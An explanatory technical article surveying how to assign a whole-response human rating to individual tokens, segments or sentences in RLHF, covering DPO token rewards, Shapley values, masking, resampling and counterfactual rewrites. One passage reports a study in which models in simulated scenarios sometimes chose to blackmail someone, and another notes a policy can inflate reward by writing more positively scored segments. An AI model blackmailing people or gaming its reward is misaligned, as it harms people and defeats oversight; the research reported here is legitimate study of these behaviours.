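A developer can train a model to score each token so that the scores add up to a prediction of people's rating for the whole answer, rather than interpreting a finished reward model. If "three weeks" appears in many disliked answers about rice and few liked ones, giving those words a low score is a simple way to fit the ratings. But other token scores can fit them just as well.

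### The token rewards inside DPO

DPO, the direct method that trains on pairs of answers, already produces token scores. It starts from the usual objective of raising the expected reward $r$ while paying a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the frozen copy of the model. The policy that does this best is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

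where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two models, plus a term for the question. As in KTO, the log-ratio is a sum over the answer's tokens. If $a_t$ is the $t$-th token and $s_t$ is the question plus the answer before that token, then

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \sum_t \big[\log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

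The first term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when DPO compares two answers. Each term in the sum, multiplied by $\beta$, is a DPO token reward, computed in practice with the trained model in place of $\pi^*$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training cuts the probability of "weeks" from 0.4 to 0.02, that token's reward is −0.30. A token whose probability hasn't changed gets a reward of zero.

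The token rewards therefore add up to the whole-response reward, apart from a constant for the question. This alone doesn't make any of them fair. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what each one measures if training succeeds completely:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is any reward the token earns directly, and $V^*(s)$ is the future reward the best policy can expect from text $s$, after subtracting the penalty for drift. The change in $V^*$ is a potential-based shaping term. When the only reward is a rating at the end, each earlier token's reward is this change, which looks like RUDDER's ideal division. But RUDDER predicts how the answer will probably turn out, while $V^*$ is calculated as if the best policy will write the rest.

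That assumption can shift blame from a false claim to the text after it. Suppose a good answer earns 1 and a bad one 0, and half of the frozen model's answers would be good. After the model writes "three weeks", 5% would still be good, because it occasionally corrects itself. When the reward comes at the end, $V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{R/\beta} \mid s]$, where $R$ is the final reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, this is 0.93 before the claim and 0.70 after it, so the claim gets −0.23. If the answer ends without a correction, the remaining −0.70 falls on the later text. RUDDER would give −0.45 to the claim and −0.05 to the rest. Even perfectly trained DPO can therefore put most of the blame on the sentences about reheating.

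### A salary and a job title

Rafailov and colleagues also examined token rewards in a real model, Pythia 2.8B, a small language model they trained with DPO on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asked for a salary of 38k to 45k and was offered 38k for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary and changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position. The altered details received low token rewards, while the rewards for other words barely changed. The second error still received a low reward even though it came after the first.

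The test was very small. It used one summary with two changed details, plus further examples in an appendix, and the evidence is coloured text rather than a count of hits and misses. Rafailov and colleagues call it qualitative and ask for a larger study. The low scores could also mean that training simply made the model more confident in predictable words, so that any surprising detail would score low. The main example can't rule this out because it contains no surprising detail that is true.

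Later examples are less encouraging. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair of answers in which DPO gave nearly the same reward to every token. A few wrong tokens scored lower, but the rewards did not reflect subtler differences between the answers. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token rewards during training and found that the top 20% of tokens by reward size at earlier stages overlapped only partly with the final top 20%. A developer who stopped training at a different point could therefore blame different tokens.

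The meaning of a token's score can also depend on the stage of training. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) treats a high token score in a rejected answer as a sign that the model is still too confident in poor text, so a high score may mark a fault that training hasn't yet corrected. Scores can also depend on exact wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) found log-ratio scorers less robust to changes in tokens than ordinary reward models, so a scorer that gives "three weeks" a low score may not do the same for "21 days".

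One important advantage of the log-ratio for thumbs data is that it doesn't need paired responses. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) shows that a developer can train it on response labels with almost any loss, then use it to score each step. On mathematics problems, a version trained as a plain classifier still improved other models' results with only one labelled response per question. Adding labels for individual steps didn't improve results further.

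### Scoring short segments

A single token is often too small to judge because its contribution depends on later text that a standard reward model can't use when it scores the token. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang et al., 2025) scores short phrases instead.

They cut the text where a language model is uncertain about what comes next. They measure this by entropy:

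$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as the probability spreads over more tokens. A token starts a new segment if the entropy exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is about the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. The reasoning is that words inside a phrase are easy to predict from its beginning, while the start of a new phrase is harder.

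In the rice answer, a cut might fall just before "three", since many storage times could follow "for". But if the model assigns a high probability to its false number, the entropy there is low and the number stays in the same segment as the harmless words before it.

The reward model gives each of the $T$ segments a score, and the answer's score is their average:

$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} r(s_t, a_t)$$

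Yin and colleagues train the model to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher average segment score, using the same logistic formula as an ordinary reward model. They chose the average because preferred answers in their data seemed better on average, and they say other datasets may need a different rule. Averaging suits the rice answer badly because one dangerous segment out of 40 contributes only a fortieth of the average. To fit a thumbs-down, the model must give that segment an extremely low score or lower the scores of other segments.

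*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a stricter rule for mathematics, in which a solution is correct only if every step is correct. This rule better suits a response with a single false storage time. It fails when a flawed solution reaches the right answer by luck, and it would also fail when a user overlooks the false time and clicks thumbs-up.

During reinforcement learning, Yin and colleagues split each segment's score evenly among its tokens. They compared segments with three other scoring units on Phi3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), and with two of those units on two other models. The table lists the win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length, and then the win rate on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge.

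| Unit that gets a score | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9 / 25.1 | 14.9 / 14.5 | 16.3 / 10.4 |
| Whole response | 27.1 / 31.3 | 19.4 / 19.5 | 21.2 / 18.7 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6 / 32.8 | – | – |
| Segment | 31.1 / 34.0 | 26.2 / 28.5 | 25.1 / 30.4 |
| Token | 27.8 / 27.2 | 22.5 / 23.2 | 23.8 / 26.0 |

Segment scores did best throughout, though they beat token scores by only 1.3 points on AlpacaEval with Llama 3. Token scores did better than whole-response scores on two of the models but worse on Arena-Hard with Phi3-mini.

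The gain depends on how the scores are scaled as well as on where the response is divided. The reward model learns from the average of the segment scores, but the policy then maximises their sum, so it can get a higher reward by writing more segments that score above zero. To prevent this, Yin and colleagues take each segment's score, subtract the typical score for its position in the response, and divide by the typical spread. When they skipped this step, the AlpacaEval result fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, far below the result with whole-response scores. Repeating a segment's full score at every token, instead of splitting it, gave 26.3%. Scaling can therefore matter more than whether segments or tokens are scored.

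### Sentences first, then tokens

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, published in July 2026, argue that token scores are too fine for such noisy labels. They keep an ordinary reward model and first divide its score among sentences. The method makes up to three variants of each sentence, each with one word deleted, and scores the answer again with each variant in place. From these changes it estimates an influence vector, which describes how the score responds to changes in that sentence's meaning. A rule based on Nash bargaining, a solution from game theory for dividing a joint gain, turns the vectors into positive quantities $u_i$, and sentence $i$ receives

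$$r_i = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\, R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is the score of the whole answer. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. It learns alongside the policy, with no labels for individual words. The advantage that a token finally gets is

$$A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\, \text{clip}(w_t/\bar w)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the whole answer's advantage, $w_t$ is the token's share, $\bar w$ is the average share, and $\lambda$ sets how far the method departs from uniform credit. The clip function keeps extreme shares within fixed limits.

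The shares are never negative, so every token in a disliked answer gets a penalty, as with ABC. If the influence vectors are at right angles to one another, the bargaining equations make each sentence's share proportional to the length of its vector. That length doesn't distinguish a helpful sentence from a harmful one, so a sound sentence that strongly raises the score can get a large share of the penalty. If all five rice sentences have equal influence, each gets a fifth of the penalty, however many tokens it has. Before clipping, each token in the 20-token false sentence then gets 2.25 times as much as a token in a 45-token sound one, only because its sentence is shorter.

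Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and compared its answers with those from ordinary training. The full method won 53.3% of comparisons and lost 38.3%. When they gave every sentence an equal share but still divided that share among its tokens, the method won 51.4% and lost 38.8%. When they kept the sentence shares set by bargaining but treated all tokens in a sentence alike, it won 48.5% and lost 39.1%. The token step therefore seems to have improved the answers more than the bargaining did, which slightly weakens an argument against fine-grained scores.

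The sentence step seemed to stabilize training more than the token step did. During the first 1,000 steps, the training objective moved by an average of 0.0113 between checkpoints under ordinary training, 0.0062 with only the token step, 0.0013 with only the sentence step and 0.0010 with both. These averages come from three runs, and their spreads are larger than the averages, so the ordering is suggestive at best. The full method took 21.2 seconds per training step, compared with 11.7 for ordinary training, mostly because it scores many altered answers.

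### Contrasting a better and a worse rewrite

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, obtain token scores from the language model's own knowledge. They show the model an answer with an instruction to rewrite it to be more helpful, correct, coherent and concise. They then show it the same answer with the opposite instruction. The model doesn't write either version. The method only records how probable each original token would be under the two instructions, $p_{\text{better}}$ and $p_{\text{worse}}$, and calculates

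$$\hat r_t = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{worse}}}\right) - 0.5 = \frac{p_{\text{better}}}{p_{\text{better}} + p_{\text{worse}}} - 0.5$$

If "weeks" has a probability of 0.2 under the first instruction and 0.6 under the second, its score is −0.25. A token that is equally probable under both gets a score of zero. Scoring all 200 tokens takes only two passes through the model.

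Some independent evidence supports the idea that changing the prompt mainly affects the relevant words. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) compared a prompt that included a user's preference for mornings with one that included no preference. In instruction-tuned models, the probabilities changed most at tokens related to that preference.

T-REG doesn't replace the whole-response labels with these scores. It trains with DPO on the labels and adds a second loss:

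$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, w \sum_t \beta\, \hat r_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum covers the tokens of both answers in a pair. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second loss, and $w$ gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Because $\hat r_t$ can have either sign, this loss can encourage good sentences in a disliked answer, which S2T-RLHF can't do.

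The accuracy of the scores is limited by what the model has learned. If it has learned the false claim that rice keeps for three weeks, it is unlikely to assign "weeks" a lower probability in a corrected version. The scores also don't depend on the rating, so they will be the same whatever the user objected to.

In the experiments, an external reward model picked the best and worst of five answers to make each pair. On Llama 3 8B, T-REG raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from DPO's 47.0% to 50.8% and the Arena-Hard rate from 35.9% to 40.3%. On Gemma-2-9B, the gains were 1.4 and 1.6 points. When Zhou, Zhang and colleagues replaced the contrasting prompts with DPO's token rewards, Llama 3 reached 49.8% and 36.9%, so the prompts helped mainly on Arena-Hard. Without the weight $w$, the rates were 48.0% and 35.1%, close to DPO's.

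Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also give three examples in which DPO's token rewards were wrong and T-REG's were right. In one, the user wanted only the first letter of "Test" capitalized, and DPO gave a positive reward to an answer entirely in capitals. In another, DPO rewarded the wrong number of dogs, and in the third it failed to reward a correct "4". The researchers chose these examples themselves, and they list as a limitation that they did not measure token accuracy.

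### Right totals, wrong places

Different sets of token scores can add up to the same total for every answer, so they fit the whole-response ratings equally well. Better answers after training therefore don't prove that the scorer gave low scores to the faulty tokens. The scorer shares its parameters across many answers, which may make it more likely to score the faulty tokens low, but only testing can show whether it does.

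Yin and colleagues swapped the roles of their two reward models. Using the ordinary one to score whole responses raised Phi3-mini's AlpacaEval result from 18.9% to 27.1%. Using it to score segments instead gave 14.4%, below the starting model, and cut answers to less than half their original length. In the opposite swap, averaging the segment model's scores into a single whole-response reward gave 27.2%. The two reward models thus worked about equally well for scoring whole responses, but their results differed by nearly 17 points when they scored segments. Poor scaling may explain part of the gap, since even the segment model did badly without its adjustments for position.

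ProcessBench directly tests whether a model can locate errors, using math solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if any. Its F1 score combines how often a scorer finds the first error in a flawed solution with how often it correctly finds none in a sound one (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026). *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) tested 8-billion-parameter reward models trained only on outcome labels. One trained on general preference data scored 23.7 out of 100 on average, and one trained on mathematical data scored 44.9. The second model's score ranged from 68.9 on school-level problems to 28.3 on the hardest set. It had learned something about where errors occur from whole-response labels, but not enough to be reliable on difficult problems.

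*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* concludes that step labels remain particularly important for ProcessBench, which measures whether a scorer finds the error. The earlier *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that step labels added nothing, but it measured how much a scorer improved models' results, which requires good total scores.

However, a scorer can learn some real information about location from whole-response labels. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a scorer trained with the same whole-response label at every token. When the researchers corrupted one token in a correct solution, the scores responded to its position. They point out that one incorrect answer token can make a solution fail, while one correct token can't make it succeed. Faults are therefore easier to learn from whole-response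 labels than strengths, at least where a single error decides the outcome. The researchers still don't claim that the scores reliably measure each token's responsibility.

### How fine should the scores be?

Small units are useful because fewer words get blamed for a negative rating they didn't cause. A method that uses the same scorer at two levels gives some idea of how much this precision helps.

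Zhou, Ji and colleagues, in *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (2025), trained a model to turn rejected answers into preferred ones and to repeat preferred answers unchanged. Each token in a new answer earns +1 until the answer first differs from the model's version of it. After that, a token gets −1 if it differs from the model's next prediction and zero if it matches. One version of training gave each token its own score, and the other gave the whole answer the sum.

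For summaries of dialogues, token scores did only slightly better than the sum. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with token scores won 81% of comparisons with the starting model, and one trained with the sum won 78%. For safety, the win rates were 81% with token scores and 64% with the sum, and token scores also preserved much more of the model's usefulness. However, the spreads reported for the safety results are wide, at 15 and 23 points. The token scores also don't locate faults accurately, because a harmless difference in wording also gets −1. Even so, the results suggest that scoring individual tokens helps more on some tasks than on others.

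Small units are harder to score because there are more quantities to estimate, each with a smaller effect on the rating. Token boundaries are also somewhat arbitrary. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) points out that spacing, capitals and punctuation can change how a tokeniser divides the same words, which changes the credit for each piece. The credit for a complete step doesn't change, because the intermediate values cancel.

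Small units can also make reward model errors more damaging by concentrating them on a few words. In a single illustrative run, with the learning rate set high to cause instability, Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that rewards under two token-level methods, ABC and SCAR, fell below zero and stayed there for much of training, while S2T-RLHF remained stable. Yin and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they lowered the entropy threshold to 1.5. This produced smaller segments and a weaker policy than thresholds of 1.75 to 2.25, at which segments averaged about three to seven words.

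Where the text is divided seems to matter as well as the size of the units. The "sentences" in Yin and colleagues' comparison ended at commas and colons as well as full stops, so many were clauses. They did worse than segments on every measure of answer quality and led to the longest answers of any unit. Dividing text at punctuation may separate words that belong together or put a true claim and a false one in the same unit.

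For a single false value, the best unit is probably a phrase, if the response is split in a way that isolates it. Otherwise, a sentence is safer, and people can agree on it, as the annotators for Fine-Grained RLHF did when judging facts. A contradiction needs a unit large enough to contain both statements, and a lecturing tone may need the whole answer. A developer who has only a thumbs-down doesn't know which of these faults the user noticed, so they can't know in advance which unit is right.

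## What does deleting or replacing a passage reveal?

Two sets of token scores can fit the same ratings but point to different passages as the cause. A developer can try to determine which passage is responsible through counterfactual ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a response and measuring how its score or outcome changes. If the rice answer scores much better without its third sentence, that sentence probably lowered the score. Ablation measures the effect of such a change, which the gradient methods described earlier only estimate.

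### Four ways to change a sentence

A developer can delete the false sentence, mask it with meaningless placeholder tokens, or rewrite it to say three days. The fourth option is resampling, in which the language model writes the answer again from that point. Suppose the original answer scores −0.7, as before, and the tests give these results:

| Operation | What replaces the false sentence | Score with it | Score without it | Effect |
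|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Nothing | −0.7 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Masking | 20 placeholder tokens | −0.7 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| Rewriting | The same sentence with "three days" | −0.7 | 0.8 | −1.5 |
| Resampling | Whatever the model writes next time | −0.6 | 0.5 | −1.1 |

The effects differ because each operation compares the false sentence with a different alternative. Deletion compares it with saying nothing about storage. An answer with no storage time is less useful than one with the right time, so the sentence looks less harmful under deletion than under rewriting. Masking leaves a gap that no real answer would contain, and here that gap cancels part of the gain from hiding the error. Rewriting compares a false storage time with a true one, which is probably the comparison a user would care about, but it requires knowing the true time.

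Both figures for resampling are averages over several new endings. The model writes one set from just after the false sentence and the other from just before it. This comparison is the closest to what reinforcement learning needs, because an advantage measures a choice against the policy's average choice. But if the model says "three weeks" in 95% of its answers, nearly all the endings that start before the false sentence will repeat the error, and the sentence will get almost no blame.

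Zhang points out that a passage's credit depends on what replaces it, how the answer continues and what scores the answer, and that changing any of these changes the quantity being measured. So there is no single correct figure for how much a sentence mattered.

The choice of method can change which sentences appear most important. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to math problems by a 14-billion-parameter model, averaging 144 sentences each. They resampled 100 times from each sentence and counted only replacements with a different meaning, which avoids the problem of repeated errors. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects on the final answer. But when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, calculations had the largest effects.

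Bogdan and colleagues also masked sentences, blocking later tokens from using the information in them. They used this to estimate how strongly each sentence influenced later ones, and these estimates had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling. They consider this substantial, because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Still, a developer who switched methods would often get a different ranking of sentences.

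### When two sentences share the blame

The simplest procedure, leave-one-out, deletes each sentence in turn and keeps all the others. It needs only five edited versions of the rice answer, but it can fail when an answer has more than one fault. Suppose the answer also claims that reheating makes old rice safe, and either false sentence alone would earn a thumbs-down. Deleting one leaves the other in place, so the rating doesn't change and both get zero blame.

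Contradictions cause the opposite problem. If one sentence gives a one-day limit and another a three-day limit, and each is defensible alone, deleting either one fixes the answer. Each sentence then gets blamed for the full penalty, so the total blame is twice the actual penalty.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it, avoids both problems. Imagine building the answer from nothing by adding its sentences in every possible order. A sentence's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added:

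$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{N!} \sum_{o} \big[v(B_{o,j} \cup \{j\}) - v(B_{o,j})\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of sentences, and the sum runs over all $N!$ orders $o$. $B_{o,j}$ is the set of sentences that come before sentence $j$ in order $o$, and $v$ gives the score of a version of the response containing only the sentences in a given set.

A thumbs-down counts as −1 and anything else as 0. If a response contains two false sentences, and either alone would cause a thumbs-down, the first one added lowers the score by 1 and the second changes nothing. Each sentence comes first in half the orders, so its average effect is −0.5. If the two sentences instead contradict each other, the score drops only when the second one is added, and each sentence's average effect is again −0.5.

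| | Two false sentences | Two sentences that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Score with only one | −1 | 0 |
| Score with both | −1 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out credit for each | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Shapley values add up to the score of the whole answer if an empty answer scores zero. But averaging gives the table's two columns the same credits even though they call for different repairs. In one case both false sentences have to be removed, while in the other removing either side of the contradiction is enough. A developer needs the scores of the separate versions to tell these cases apart.

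An equal split is also less fair than it looks if one of the contradictory sentences is true. In the earlier example, the reward model detected only the conflict between the false storage time and a later correct warning, and RED put all the blame on the warning. Shapley values still give the warning half the blame.

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of a response's $N$ sentences, or $2^N$ versions. That is 32 versions for five sentences, about a million for 20, and roughly $10^{60}$ if the units are 200 tokens instead. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead fits a causal model to whatever edits are available, so it can use more information than one deletion per sentence provides.

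### Shapley values as training rewards

SCAR, the method from Cao and colleagues, uses Shapley values as rewards during training. It divides a short answer into tokens, a medium one into grammatical phrases and a long one into sentences. To score a version with some units missing, it replaces them with blank spaces and runs the reward model. Cao and colleagues describe the blanks as a practical approximation and say it would be better to have the policy fill the gaps and average the results. Each unit's Shapley value becomes a reward at the unit's last token. The rewards add up to the original score, so SCAR doesn't change the best policy.

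To reduce computation, SCAR uses a variant called the Owen value. A program arranges the units into nested groups. To calculate a unit's credit, SCAR tries different combinations within that unit's group but includes or omits each other group as a whole. The number of versions then grows with the square of the number of units instead of doubling with each added unit.

Cao and colleagues trained three small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, and averaged the results over five runs. The figures are reward-model scores on test questions:

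| Task | Single final reward | Even spread | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Chat | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Spreading the reward evenly over all tokens produced only part of SCAR's gain on film reviews and almost none of it on summaries, and it made the chat model worse. The way SCAR divides the reward therefore seems to matter, not just how often it gives rewards. Training maximised the same scores used to measure these gains, so comparisons by other language models are better evidence of quality. Those models preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time and its chat answers 56.3% of the time.

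Scoring phrases instead of single tokens cut the time SCAR needed for 1,000 training steps on summaries from 48 hours to 7 on one graphics processor, with similar rewards. Each version was run only once because the token version required so much computation.

In a film review sentence about scenes that were "initially disturbing to sit through" but led to a "moving story", SCAR gave "disturbing" a credit of −0.5 and "moving" +4.0. ABC, which splits the reward according to attention weights, put much of the credit on the final full stop. SCAR's credits are more sensible here, though one example can't show how often they are right.

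The main weakness is that the reward model has to score text with missing passages. Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, argue that standard reward models trained on preferences can't do this. They apply a similar method to product search, where a search engine does the scoring and can handle any phrase. In their illustration, adding "coats" to two other phrases raises the quality of the search results from 0.50 to 0.72. The credit each phrase received correlated only weakly (0.29) with how well that phrase worked as a search by itself, though more strongly than attention weights did (0.08).

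Nath and colleagues also test only unbroken runs of text, so with a cap on run length, the number of versions grows in proportion to the number of units. This works better for a search query than for an answer whose third and fifth sentences contradict each other. If no run is longer than two sentences, no version contains both sentences, so the contradiction never appears. If runs can be any length, the fifth sentence gets three times as much blame as the third, only because more of the runs that lead up to it contain the other sentence.

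*SSVPO* applies Shapley values to mathematical solutions, reordering the reasoning steps to measure what each one contributes. It relies on a final answer that a program can check, and other kinds of ablation do too.

### Masking the steps of a solution

Khandoga, Yuan and Sankarapu (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Credit*, measure how much each part of a solution supports the final answer. If $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning and $a$ the final answer, the effect of masking a span $s$ is

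$$D(s) = \log P(a \mid x, r_{-s}) - \log P(a \mid x, r)$$

where $r_{-s}$ is the reasoning with padding tokens in place of the span. A large fall in the answer's probability means that the span was important. The policy provides these probabilities, so the method needs no reward model. It tests up to ten spans per solution and converts their importance into weights between 0.5 and 4. These multiply the advantage that each token would get under uniform credit.

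In one problem, the model has to work out how many of a buffet's 36 dishes someone who avoids mango can eat. The step that calculates a sixth of 36 had the highest importance, at 806, and the final subtraction had the lowest, at 102. Once the solution has counted the mango dishes, the model can find the answer even with the subtraction masked.

Khandoga and colleagues trained three models on school-level mathematics problems, with three runs of each version. They also tried weights that were random and weights that gave the least important spans the most credit. The table shows test accuracy:

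| Model | Uniform credit | Weights from masking | Random weights | Inverted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4% | 84.3% | 82.5% | 81.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6% | 86.7% | 85.8% | 85.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2% | 78.9% | 78.1% | 76.4% |

The gains are small, about one percentage point, and only Qwen2.5-3B's was statistically significant at the end of training. Inverted weights did worse than uniform credit on all three models, which is more convincing evidence that the method finds something real. Masking added 32% to 74% to the training time.

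A step can be important without being at fault, though. Steps can be important for reaching a wrong answer as well as a right one, and average importance was nearly the same in correct and incorrect solutions. In a failed solution, the method concentrates the penalty on the steps that most support the wrong answer, which may include correct calculations made before a mistake.

Masking made the final answer more likely for 3.5% of spans, which Khandoga and colleagues call distractors. Distractors were more common in correct solutions (about 4.9% of spans) than in incorrect ones (about 3.2%). Khandoga and colleagues note that 76% of distractors were in incorrect solutions and take this as a sign that redundant reasoning is associated with failure, but 83% of all the spans they analysed were in incorrect solutions. In an incorrect solution, a distractor also makes the wrong answer less likely,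 so it may be one of the better parts.

This method would be hard to apply to the rice answer, because all five sentences are part of what the user asked for and there is no final answer whose probability could fall. Khandoga and colleagues had a similar difficulty with computer programs, where many parts have to be right at once. Their best pass rate was 53.7%, compared with 54.2% for uniform credit. They also attribute this result to their method of choosing spans, which looked mainly for arithmetic.

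### Writing the rest of the answer again

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, use resampling to measure how each step changes the chance of success. The model writes $K$ new endings from the text so far, $s_t$, and the average reward of those endings is the text's value. A step's advantage is the change in value from before it to after it:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k), \qquad \hat A_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

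Here $\eta_k$ is the answer with the $k$-th new ending, and $R$ is 1 if its final result is correct and 0 otherwise. In one algebra problem, the model had a 40% chance of success both at the start and after the first step. After the second step, which multiplied out an expression, it succeeded every time. That step gets +0.6 and the other four steps get zero.

VinePPO uses these averages in place of PPO's additional network, the value network. Kazemnejad and colleagues checked value networks against averages over 256 new endings. By a standard measure of fit, the networks looked well trained, but for most of training they did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Their errors also grew towards the end of a solution, which the researchers suspect is because early steps resemble the training data while later ones vary more. Some reward models have a similar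 problem, predicting totals well but misjudging the steps.

With nine endings per step, VinePPO outperformed the other methods on both sets of mathematics problems. On the harder set, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.0% with VinePPO, 42.8% with PPO and 36.4% with GRPO. A 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 23.0%, 18.1% and 17.8%, respectively. With only one new ending per step, VinePPO brought the smaller model to 19.9%, still above both other methods. Each round of training took longer than with PPO, but VinePPO passed PPO's best result in about two-thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model and one-third on the smaller.

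This seems to conflict with the finding by Singh and colleagues that the benefit of step rewards from resampling doesn't justify the extra computation. The two studies used different models and algorithms, and they also set different budgets. Kazemnejad and colleagues gave every method the same number of training answers, 64 per question. Singh and colleagues used the computation saved by uniform credit to train on many more answers, which gave uniform credit its advantage.

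Sampling nine endings from the start of each sentence in the rice answer would produce 45 new answers. A program can mark 45 mathematical solutions almost instantly, but the person who clicked thumbs-down won't read 45 answers about rice, so a reward model has to score them. These answers are complete, so resampling, unlike RED and SCAR, doesn't require the reward model to score fragments. But sampling more endings can't correct the reward model's mistakes.

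### Edits change more than intended

Deleting the third sentence removes the false claim, but it also shortens the answer and may leave a later phrase such as "after that" with nothing to refer to. Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with masking. Padding tokens don't appear in the middle of sentences during a model's early training, so masking may not show what would happen if the information were absent.

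If the model continues writing after an edit, it may also ignore or undo the change. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop into models' reasoning in simulated scenarios where the models sometimes decide to blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences and sentences taken from other contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. In the text around the insertion, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences had no visible effect, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

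Macar and colleagues also found that models often bring back an idea after someone removes it. In the rice answer, a developer might change "three weeks" to "three days" and let the model write the last two sentences again. If the model returns to three weeks, the new answer will be as bad as the old one, and the original sentence will look harmless.

Rewriting a passage and leaving the rest alone avoids this problem, but a language model asked to change one thing often changes others as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose rewriting twice. Suppose a response $y$ has some attribute, such as a positive tone, and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ and $\text{Re}(y,1)$ are rewrites without it and with it. They estimate the attribute's effect on reward model $R$ as

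$$\delta = R\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x, \text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so its habits should affect both scores equally and cancel.

One test of RATE added typing errors to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. A reward model's score should depend on the errors and not on the first letter. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the errors without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and again scored −5.6. RATE compares the two rewrites, so its estimate is zero. Across the whole set, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many errors the reviews contained, while estimates from a single rewrite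 moved further from zero as errors increased.

The correction also matters for real reward models, where comparing the average scores of long and short responses suggested a much stronger preference for length than RATE found. Some of the bias towards length that researchers attribute to reward models may therefore come from the data they use to measure it.

For the rice answer, the rewriter would change the storage time to three days and then back to three weeks, and the developer would compare the two rewrites. Reber and colleagues prove that their method is right on average if the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and have separate, additive effects on the score. The first condition may well fail here, because a model asked to put a dangerous claim back might soften it or add a warning, which it would have no reason to do when removing the claim.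 The unwanted changes also cancel out only on average, so a developer with one disliked answer would need to repeat the rewrites several times.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of why a reward model preferred one response to another by adding the supposedly preferred feature to the worse response and removing it from the better one. An explanation passed only if both scores changed as predicted. GPT-4o's explanations passed 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. Training smaller models on the test results produced better explanations, but more than half still failed. Some of the failures may have been caused by imperfect rewrites, because the study compared each rewrite with its original, without RATE's correction. Even so, the feature that seems to explain a score often isn't what caused it.

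### The user never rates the edited answer

The user gave a thumbs-down only to the original answer, so a reward model usually has to score the edited versions. If deleting the third sentence raises the score, the developer has learned something about the reward model. The result explains the user's rating only if the reward model gave the answer a low score for the same reason the user disliked it.

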